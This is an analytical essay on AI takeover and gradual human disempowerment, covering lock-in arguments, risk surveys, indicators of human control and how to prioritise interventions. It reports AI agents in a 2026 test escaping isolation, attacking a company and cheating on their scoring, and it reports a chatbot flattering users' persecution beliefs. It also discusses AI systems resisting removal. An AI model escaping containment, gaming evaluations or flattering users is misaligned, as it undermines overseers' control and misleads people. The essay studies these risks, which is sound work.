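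MacAskill isn't certain that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. This is a judgement about technologies that don't exist yet. Most of the mechanisms assume that AI can reliably follow fixed goals, but AI systems that took control because their developers couldn't give them the right goals might also struggle to pass on their own goals to their successors.

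### Why it might not last

Every past empire has fallen or changed beyond recognition, including many whose rulers expected them to last forever. This is the obvious evidence against lock-in, and it is good evidence that a particular AI regime would eventually fall. It is much weaker evidence that people would regain power when that happened, because other humans took over each time, and in thousands of years none of these changes has given chimpanzees more say over the planet.

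Destruction can also outlast the people responsible for it. MacAskill mentions the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 people. Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350 and hasn't returned, even though popes long ago lost the power to launch such a crusade.

A better objection is that even an AI system with fixed goals may not behave in a fixed way. As it learned about the world, new evidence could change how it pursued those goals and what it took them to mean. A system instructed to protect "persons" might have to decide whether the word covers uploaded minds, altered humans or animals with enhanced intelligence. Consulting the original copy would help only up to a point, because it might judge badly without knowing about these beings, and learning about them might shift its concepts too.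 Over a million years, such drift could change an AI regime greatly, but we can't assume that the regime would return power to people.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would still face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" isn't really at issue. He may be right, but that could be too late for people on Earth to regain anything, since the Sun may make the planet too hot for complex life in about 500 million years. MacAskill wants enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, so that humanity doesn't settle on bad ones too soon. Hanson also points out that such a power might itself become hard to remove.

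Some people doubt that anyone can predict the effects of their actions far enough ahead for the permanence of a loss of control to matter. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates how soon the world might change so much that past trends no longer help in assessing a policy. Answers from a forecasting tournament on existential risk imply a 0.05% to 0.7% chance of such a change each year. At 0.2%, there is an even chance that the world will still look mostly like today's in 350 years. The paper itself assumes 2%, partly because the world might become unrecognisable in ways other than catastrophe and explosive growth. At that rate, the even chance comes after 34 years. However, these figures are about how long today's world will last. An AI takeover would itself be such a change, and whatever followed it could last much longer.

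### Events that cancel earlier influence

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models mathematically how influence fades. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

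The benefit of the research lasts only until a cancelling event, after which it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. A negative cancelling event destroys the civilisation anyway, perhaps in a war thousands of years later. A positive one produces a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none, for instance when another intelligent species evolves on Earth.

In a simplified version, let cancelling events arrive at a constant rate $c$, so that the chance of having avoided them until time $t$ is $e^{-ct}$. If a surviving civilisation stays on Earth and produces value $v$ each year, saving it is worth

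$$\int_0^\infty v\,e^{-ct}\,dt=\frac{v}{c}.$$

If civilisation instead spreads through space and its yearly value grows with the cube of time, as $vt^3$, saving it is worth $6v/c^4$. Making cancelling events ten times rarer therefore multiplies the benefit by ten if civilisation stays on Earth, but by 10,000 if it spreads through space.

Uncertainty about $c$ makes the result stranger. Suppose someone is 99% confident that $c$ is 1% a year, but allows a 1% chance that it is one in a million. For a civilisation that stays on Earth, the expected benefit is

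$$v\,(0.99\times100+0.01\times1{,}000{,}000)=10{,}099\,v,$$

and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that this person considers very unlikely. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion with his full models. The case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Tarsney said in a talk on the paper that this leaves a worry about how to respond to such probabilities.

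His framework can also show what would make the effect of preventing a loss of control last. Leaving extinction aside, if people who have control would lose it at an annual rate $\lambda$ and people who have lost it would regain it at an annual rate $\rho$, the difference that prevention makes fades at the rate $\lambda+\rho$. Preventing a loss today would therefore add an average of $1/(\lambda+\rho)$ years of human control. If AI rule would last forever but people who avoided it had a 0.1% chance of losing control each year afterwards, prevention would add 1,000 years. If people under AI rule also had a 0.1% chance of regaining control each year, it would add 500.

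Even if AI rule were permanent, preventing it would be astronomically important only if human control also became very secure. Similarly, the constant-risk model gives survival an enormous value only if the dangerous period ends. Tarsney explicitly requires both that the state people aim for persists once they reach it and that the alternative persists if they fail.

He also thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle than powerlessness. A constitution might last for a very long time if it were strong enough to resist bad leaders and flexible enough to suit new circumstances, but people may not know how to write one. A law that let people overrule AI systems would face the same problem.

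### If only extinction lasts

MacAskill and Assadi use the term "persistence scepticism" for the view that only the extinction of civilisation has lasting effects. If the sceptics are right, Bostrom's Maxipok covers too much, because dictatorships and bad AI rule would eventually fade.

*Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that scepticism supports a narrower principle, Max-PS, which is to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. The change matters most for AI alignment, which Ord ranks as the highest priority. AI systems that killed every human would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, which would count as human-originating because humans built those systems. Under Max-PS, alignment work therefore has almost no long-term value.

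Alignment work would still have some value under Max-PS if AI systems might take over and then leave nothing behind, perhaps by destroying one another. Suppose a takeover is 10% likely and 5% of takeovers end that way. The loss that alignment work could prevent would then have a probability of 0.5%, instead of 10%. People could also support the work because they don't want to die, but that reason concerns people alive now and doesn't depend on whether anything lasts.

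Even extinction may have less lasting effects than the sceptics assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody on Earth did. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that our part of the universe stays empty. If replacement civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first seems.

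Someone who rejects Max-PS because they expect AI civilisation to be worse than human civilisation is predicting the quality of life in the very distant future, which the sceptics say nobody can influence. If we can make that prediction, MacAskill sees no strong reason to dismiss similar ones about whether the United States or China becomes dominant. One reply is that human societies resemble one another far more than they resemble a society of AI systems. MacAskill answers that human-directed futures could still differ enormously in value.

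An intermediate position is that human regimes and values change, but humanity would not regain power after losing it to AI. This could justify alignment work without requiring any constitution to last a million years. The many empires that fell to other humans neither count against this position nor confirm it, since humans have never lost control to another species or to machines. Anyone who holds it still has to argue that AI systems would use the future worse than people would, or that self-government is worth keeping for its own sake.

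## What the forecasts and measurements show

No AI system has ever taken power from humanity, so all the evidence about how likely this is or how long it would last is indirect. The three ways of modelling the risk need different evidence. Endpoint models need probabilities that events will happen by a given date, such as everyone dying before 2100. Trajectory models need evidence about how long changes last, which comes mostly from history. Transition models need measurements of how much people depend on AI and how easily they could stop.

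Researchers have produced many probability estimates, a few measurements of dependence, and very little on whether people could reverse that dependence. Most of the estimates either combine disempowerment with extinction or leave out disempowerment.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In one question, the group asks how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

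When 1,321 researchers answered this question in 2023, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

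The doubled median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. In 2023, at most half of the researchers gave 10% or more. In 2024, when AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% did. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

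Nobody can tell how much of the probability in these answers is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. Respondents also have to make a value judgement to interpret the word "similarly". Two people who expect the same future could give very different probabilities if one leaves out the comfortable world under AI rule, thinking it far better than extinction, and the other includes it because they value self-government.

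The answers also depend on wording in ways that are hard to defend. In 2023 AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But the median answer was 10% and the mean 19.4%, both higher than for the general question. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

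Another question from 2023 came closer to a trajectory model. Researchers had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. About 64% gave some probability to both extremes. On average, researchers gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. Some may not have considered disempowerment extremely bad, or spreading probabilities over several options may have lowered the figure. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, and no question covered how much value would remain if humans survived without control.

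A survey figure also means little without a description of who answered. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to their audience, the mean answer was 50.5% before the event began. This doesn't show that AI researchers are too optimistic, because the audience had chosen to come and the organisers had changed the wording slightly.

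*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes selection effects and framing effects as well-documented problems with expert surveys. The 2024 round contains an example of framing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they didn't put the chance at 50% until 2098. A group whose answers to such similar questions differ by 56 years probably can't estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment to within a few percentage points.

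### Forecasts of extinction alone

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about extinction separately. One of its forecasting tournaments produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Individual forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the most extreme 5% of answers at each end.

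The tournament counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000, so a world of eight billion people living comfortably would not count. The institute's more recent questions have a similar limitation. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The answer to that question would be no if AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone.

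It is tempting to subtract the 3% from AI Impacts' 10% and conclude that survival without control has a probability of 7%. But different people gave these answers in different years, and the tournament's question covered only this century while AI Impacts' general question had no deadline. Medians also can't be subtracted like this, even when the same people answer both questions. Suppose three forecasters give these probabilities:

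| | Extinction | Survival without control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Forecaster B | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Forecaster C | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Subtracting the medians gives 8% for survival without control, four times the actual median.

Many of the warnings that researchers at AI companies gave in September 2026 were about extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they have different deadlines and conditions.

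Some warnings that appear alongside predictions of extinction are about loss of control. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Humanity could lose control without going extinct. The headline groups Christiano with people who predicted that everyone might die, and many readers will have missed the difference.

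Members of the public distinguish extinction from loss of control when asked about each separately. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. So at least 10% thought loss of control was likely but destruction was not. However, the question was about controlling AI, and losing that control is a much weaker condition than humans permanently losing their influence over civilisation.

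| Who answered | Event | Answer | Would the comfortable world count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Only for those who consider it about as severe as extinction |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | As above |
| Tournament forecasters | Extinction from AI this century | Near 3% | No |
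| American adults, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | 53% call it likely | Probably not |
| American adults, October 2025 | AI becomes too advanced for humans to control | 63% call it likely | Yes, but so would much milder failures |

### Dividing the risk by scenario

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligence, war, deliberate misuse, and the two stories in *What failure looks like*. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

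This survey is more informative than the combined question about how people might lose control. One of its scenarios is a slow loss of influence, which an analyst who studied only sudden takeovers would miss. But the scenarios describe causes, and most of them could lead to either extinction or survival. A war, for example, could kill everyone or leave a dictator in charge. The survey's questions were also conditional on a catastrophe having occurred, so we can't use the answers to estimate how likely one is. Greenblatt has still given the closest thing to an estimate of survival, and he based it on his own judgement.

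There has been little progress on this question since. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 37.9% considered malicious use the main danger of the next ten years. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, another 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and weakened institutions, and a smaller share chose AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The poll was small, and it asked for people's main worry, which reflects both how likely they think a danger is and how bad it would be.

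Other surveys include events that would take influence away from most people but not everyone. In a study that MIT published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, as IDM reports. Centralisation of power was one of five that stayed above 10% when the researchers modelled cost-effective measures against them. However, the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a large hurricane can cause that much damage. Most of the events it covers would therefore leave humanity's long-run influence intact.

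According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Without that assumption about AI, the median forecaster expected little change in the number of authoritarian states among the largest economies. The forecast is useful because people can check it within 15 years. But it concerns human dictatorship, and authoritarian governments have often fallen.

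More forecasting may not settle much. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which experts with opposing views of AI risk discussed their disagreements for several months and barely converged. An analyst who needs the probability that humanity survives without control has to build it from separate judgements about takeover, deaths and recovery, and nearly all of these are guesses. Measurements of what is already happening are based on observation, but they don't measure influence directly.

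### Labour's share of income

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses labour's share of income as one sign of how much the economy depends on people, with a starting value of roughly 60%. A large fall would matter because strikes would have less effect and governments would rely less on workers' taxes.

In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its figures began in 1947. The gap of about six percentage points from the 60% baseline doesn't show that AI has already reduced workers' share by that much, because the baseline covers the whole economy and different ways of treating self-employed people's income can move the share by several points. The US share was also above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and much of its fall came in the 2000s, long before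 modern language models. Economists have blamed the fall on global trade, weaker unions and more powerful companies.

A fall in labour's share of income wouldn't prove that people had lost influence, even if AI clearly caused it, because the labour share doesn't show who owns the machines. Wages could drop to 20% of income whether every citizen owned an equal share of the machines or a few hundred people owned them all.

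Labor's share of income could also stay high while people lost control. If a hospital kept all its doctors at full pay, but they approved every AI recommendation because they no longer knew how to question one, its wage bill would not change. Spending is also a poor measure of dependence. A rich country spends only a few percent of its income on electricity, but almost everything would stop without it. If AI becomes cheap, it could account for a tiny share of income while running most of the economy.

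### How much of the work AI does

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figures companies report have risen quickly since then. They matter because AI that did most AI research could speed up its own development, leaving people less time to react.

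Self-reported shares of code written by AI may be unreliable, because a company that sells AI has a commercial reason to emphasise what its products can do, and outsiders usually can't check the figures. It is also unclear what these shares show about human control. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand, and programs called compilers now produce nearly all of them. Programmers kept control because a compiler translates what they write in a predictable way. AI makes more choices of its own, so it matters whether the engineers who review its code understand it and can reject it.

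Review can also weaken without any change in the company's rules. Suppose ten engineers review all of a company's code, and AI increases its output tenfold. If the same ten engineers work the same hours, they have a tenth as long for each line, but the company could still truthfully say that a person approves every change. Detecting the loss of influence would require measuring how many deliberately planted faults the reviewers caught and whether the company could carry on for a month without AI.

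Experts disagree about how much research automation will speed up AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Progress that fast would give governments much less time to write laws, but they might still be able to enforce existing ones.

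Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. The interviewees' most common worries were concentrated power and progress that speeds up out of public view. In both cases some people would still be in charge, at least at first, but everyone else would know less and have less say.

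### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study by Anthropic researchers and others, comes closer to measuring influence. It covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models rate the conversations for signs that Claude might distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

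Severe cases were rare:

| What the conversation might distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

In some of these conversations, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that other people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user appeared to send it word for word. Such conversations were much more common when the topic was relationships or lifestyle, and they became more common over time. Users also rated them higher than average, which is worrying because a company that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

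Rare cases can still affect many people. One hundred million conversations a day would include about 77,000 severe cases of possible belief distortion at a rate of 1 in 1,300.

These cases are only "possible" ones because the researchers mostly saw the conversations and not what happened afterwards. Someone who sends an apology that Claude wrote may have wanted to say exactly that and delegated only the writing. She loses influence only if she becomes unable to decide what she wants to say or to say it without help, which a transcript rarely shows. The study also covers one company's product, and AI models made the ratings, so the exact rates could be different elsewhere.

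It is also hard to draw conclusions about humanity from data on individuals. A thousand people with distorted beliefs don't amount to a loss of control if millions of others can outvote them. And every user could think clearly but still be unable to overrule the AI systems that run the economy. The study measures people's ability to form their own goals, which they need to govern themselves, but not their collective power to achieve them.

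### When AI agents exceeded their authority

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to cheat on it. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's researchers didn't know about the attack during the test, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

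This is good evidence that isolation can fail and that large numbers of agents can cooperate on something nobody asked them to do. It is also much better evidence than a survey, because it actually happened rather than being imagined. But the agents were trying to get a test score, and people could still investigate them, publish the results and change how they ran such tests.

We can separate what the incident supports from what it doesn't by writing the chance of a permanent loss of control as

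$$P(\text{permanent loss})=P(\text{loss})\times P(\text{permanent}\mid\text{loss}).$$

Suppose someone thinks developers' safeguards are equally likely to be strong, with a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, or weak, with a 50% chance. After one breach that year, she should be about 91% confident that the safeguards are weak, since $0.5/(0.5+0.05)\approx0.91$. That could raise her estimate of $P(\text{loss})$. It gives her almost no reason to change $P(\text{permanent}\mid\text{loss})$, because a brief escape that people discovered is little evidence of whether people could remove AI systems that had already taken over.

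The incidents also have little to do with the slow route to disempowerment, in which people hand over authority willingly. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of the economy and society, "we are handing over more and more power to it." That is a fair description if people can't take the power back, but otherwise they have only delegated the work.

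### What a good indicator would measure

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest thinking about a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

$$G(t)=C_{\text{AI}}(t)-C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

They admit that nobody has agreed on units for either quantity, so the gap can't be measured yet. They also point out that a growing gap doesn't necessarily mean people have lost control, since their safeguards may have had plenty of margin, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous.

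A more practical starting point is to define control as the ability to set and achieve goals. Chin and colleagues divide this ability into four parts, which they apply to individuals, groups and humanity as a whole. People in control can set goals and change them later. They have a working loop of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which is known in cybernetics as requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned.

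Researchers could measure something about each part. For goals, they could check how often elections or new laws change what automated systems do. For the loop, they could check whether officials can discover a fault without relying on the AI system that caused it, and how long they take to correct it. Rising correction times could also be an early warning of a threshold.

Capacity is the easiest part to quantify. Suppose AI makes a million decisions a day about loans, benefits and medical care, and 100 people each review 50 of them, or 0.5% of the total. If one decision in 10,000 is seriously wrong, there are 100 bad decisions a day, and random checks will find one about every two days on average. Even if the reviewers are excellent at their jobs and can reverse any decision, about 99.5% of the mistakes will get past them. To measure alignment, researchers could check whether a ministry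 or company kept pursuing a target after the public had clearly rejected it.

Average influence across all of humanity could hide the difference between a democracy and a dictatorship, because the dictator's influence goes up as everyone else's goes down. A good indicator would measure who has influence as well as how much there is. It also shouldn't depend on AI gaining power, since Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control simply because AI disrupts the things they rely on.

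An indicator also has to measure people's ability to change things, and not just how often they do. If nobody has overruled an AI system for five years, it may be because everyone is happy with it or because nobody can. One way to express the difference is

$$I=P(\text{change}\mid\text{people want it})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{people don't want it}).$$

Suppose governments change a policy within two years 80% of the time when most people want them to, and 10% of the time when most people don't. Then $I$ is 0.7. If the figures are 80% and 75%, people who want a change get it just as often, but $I$ is only 0.05 because their wishes make almost no difference.

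In 2014, political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with what ordinary citizens, rich citizens and interest groups wanted. They concluded that ordinary citizens had little independent influence, although critics replied that ordinary citizens usually get what they want anyway because they so often agree with the rich. Because people's influence was limited and hard to measure well before AI could replace anyone, researchers need a baseline from before widespread automation. Otherwise, they may blame AI for weaknesses that already existed.

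Even a well-designed version of $I$ would fail if AI shaped what people wanted. A government could respond to every wish of its citizens and score close to 1, even if the AI systems advising both the government and the citizens had determined those wishes. Researchers would need to combine $I$ with evidence about how people form their views, such as the kind *Who's in Charge?* collects.

The hardest thing to measure is whether people could take back a decision they had delegated long ago, because they may never have tried. They could find out through drills, such as running a city's traffic system without AI for a day or having hospital staff allocate beds by hand for a week each year. Organisations might skip these drills, partly because they cost money and would sometimes make services worse. The drills would show only that people could recover from a failure or take over from a system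 that let them switch it off. A power-seeking AI system could behave perfectly during every drill and resist only when people seriously tried to remove it.

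## How each model sets priorities and chooses interventions

Governments, companies and donors have to decide how to respond to these risks long before anyone has good measurements of human influence. An analyst using an endpoint model looks for the interventions that make catastrophe least likely. An analyst using a trajectory model also considers how good the future would be without a catastrophe and how bad it would be with one. With a transition model, the analyst looks for interventions that would keep people able to change course.

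### What one percentage point is worth

With $P$ for the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, $K$ for the value of the future if humanity avoids it and $D$ for its value if it doesn't (the earlier $L$), the future's expected value is

$$PK+(1-P)D.$$

Suppose the best future humanity could feasibly achieve is worth 1, and that $P$ is 0.8, $K$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 0.02. The future is then worth 0.244. Raising any of the three numbers by 0.01 increases this value, but by different amounts, and the ranking of those amounts changes if $P$ is 0.2 instead.

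| Improvement of 0.01 | Gain if $P=0.8$ | Gain if $P=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe less likely ($P$) | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Better future without a catastrophe ($K$) | 0.0080 | 0.0020 |
| Better future after a catastrophe ($D$) | 0.0020 | 0.0080 |

These inputs are invented, but many others would produce the same reversal. Reducing the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $0.01(K-D)$ however likely catastrophe is. Improving $K$ only helps if humanity avoids catastrophe, so it is worth less as catastrophe becomes more likely, while improving $D$ is worth more. People who expect a catastrophe therefore have the most reason to work on making a loss of control less bad, and not only on preventing it, because they think it will probably happen.

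The table doesn't show what to fund, because equal steps can have very different costs. Raising $D$ from 0.02 to 0.03 means making the future after a catastrophe 50% better, while raising $K$ from 0.30 to 0.31 is an improvement of only about 3%. When $P$ is 0.8, a point of $K$ is worth about 2.9 times as much as a point of $P$, but if it costs five times as much, prevention is the better buy.

The order also depends on how good the future would be without a catastrophe. If $K$ were 0.9, a point of prevention would be worth 0.0088 and a point of $K$ only 0.008. Maxipok works well in this kind of world.

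An endpoint model includes only the first row of the table. A transition model breaks that row down. Leaving extinction aside, the 20% chance of catastrophe could be the product of a 40% chance that people lose control and a 50% chance that they never regain it if they do. Raising the chance of recovery from 50% to 60% would then cut the chance of catastrophe to 16%, as would cutting the chance of losing control from 40% to 32%. Someone who asked only how to prevent a takeover would overlook the option of improving the chance of recovery.

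### The case for better futures

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as making survival more likely. He defines Surviving as the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. He measures that value against the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

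He judges each problem by its scale, how neglected it is, and how much progress extra work would bring (its tractability). On scale, he thinks the chance of survival is above 80% but that a surviving future would be less than 10% as good as it could be. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating all risk of catastrophe this century would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

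Nobody could make every surviving future ideal, but the ratio of 36 also holds for removing 1% of each problem. The ratio depends much more on the assumption that surviving futures will usually be poor. If they were worth 90% of the best feasible future, eliminating catastrophe would add 18% of that future's value, and perfecting the surviving futures would add only 8%.

In a supplement, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell add that preventing a catastrophe tends to save worse worlds than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The future they save is worth 1.9% on average, compared with 10% across both kinds of world. MacAskill and Trammell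 accept that the effect could go the other way. For instance, if computers could in principle do far more with each calculation, an AI takeover might be more likely and a future without one might be more valuable.

They estimate that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times the scale of near-term catastrophe, with a range of 1.9 to 9,801 times. They also guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected. Shulman and Thornley could justify heavy spending on preventing catastrophes from the interests of living Americans alone, but very few people would pay anything to ensure that distant galaxies are used well.

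That same lack of demand makes Flourishing harder to work on. It may be much easier to persuade people to act on a danger they already fear than to care about something new, and some will resist measures such as rights for AI systems that they profit from owning. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules about space or AI rights usually need governments to agree. Many of these questions will also arise later than the dangers to survival. By then, AI may be able to do the research itself, and early work may turn out to be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell say that if the case for Flourishing fails, it will probably be because progress is too difficult.

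They reply that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, when they were sceptical of it themselves, and that years of research and new organisations then made it tractable. People could start with smaller versions of the later problems, such as who owns minerals from asteroids, before anyone has to decide who owns other star systems. The AI takeover precedent is a good reason to find out whether this work is tractable, but it isn't much evidence that it will be, since people remember fields that succeeded better than ones that failed.

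They think tractability is 10 to 100 times lower for Flourishing, which roughly cancels its neglectedness. Given the hundredfold difference in scale, their estimates imply that an extra dollar should do about 100 times as much good there, but they conclude only that the two are at least roughly comparable. This caution seems right, because all three factors are rough guesses and an error in any of them affects the result.

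#### Where survival without control fits

MacAskill's introduction gives permanent disempowerment as an example of failing to survive. Under the supplement's narrower definition, a future counts as non-survival only if its value is within 0.1% of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100%. An AI takeover that preserved 2% of the possible value would count as survival, and making such a takeover less bad would count as Flourishing.

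MacAskill and Trammell admit this is unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that line too blurry. They also thought it would be wrong to set the value of a future without human control to zero, partly because some people should be trying to increase that value. These are good reasons to keep $D$ as a separate term when asking what happens to people who lose control.

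#### Whose idea of flourishing?

Nearly everyone wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but people disagree deeply about what a flourishing future would contain. Trying to increase $K$ could therefore become an attempt to make one's own values win. MacAskill replies that nobody should commit to a particular vision now. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Existential risk would probably be very low there, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures were still open.

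Viatopia is close to what a transition model would protect, since the ability to revise past decisions matters in both. But the two could still differ, because a society could be on course for an excellent future while no human had any say in it. MacAskill allows that a society run by AI systems might reach a near-best future if those systems had the right moral views and acted on them.

Other reasons to favour survival don't depend on the size of the future. MacAskill accepts that people have special obligations to those alive now, which generally support preventing catastrophe. If better values and institutions fade over time, as persistence sceptics believe, work on Flourishing loses most of its long-run benefit, while the benefit of preventing extinction may last.

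### Seven interventions compared

Most of the measures in the table come from one essay in MacAskill's series. The verdicts follow from each model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how much any of these measures would change $P$, $K$ or $D$. The endpoint column uses the wider definition of catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment.

| Intervention | Endpoint model | Trajectory model | Transition model | Agreement |
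|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Strong support, because takeover becomes less likely | Strong support, but the values matter too | Helpful but incomplete, because obedient AI can still replace people | Mostly agree |
| Slowing AI development | Support if people use the time to make AI safer | Support if it leads to better permanent decisions | Support, because institutions have time to adapt | Mostly agree |
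| Preventing concentration of power | Support if it prevents permanent dictatorship, unless it worsens a race | Strong support | Strong support | Conflict if safety requires central control |
| Preserving human roles in the economy and the state | Little value unless losing them leads to catastrophe | Depends on whether better decisions outweigh lost output | Strong support for roles that let people refuse or overrule | Conflict over cost |
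| Expiry clauses on irreversible decisions | Risky if they let a safety rule lapse | Support, because people can correct mistakes | Strong support | Conflict over safety treaties |
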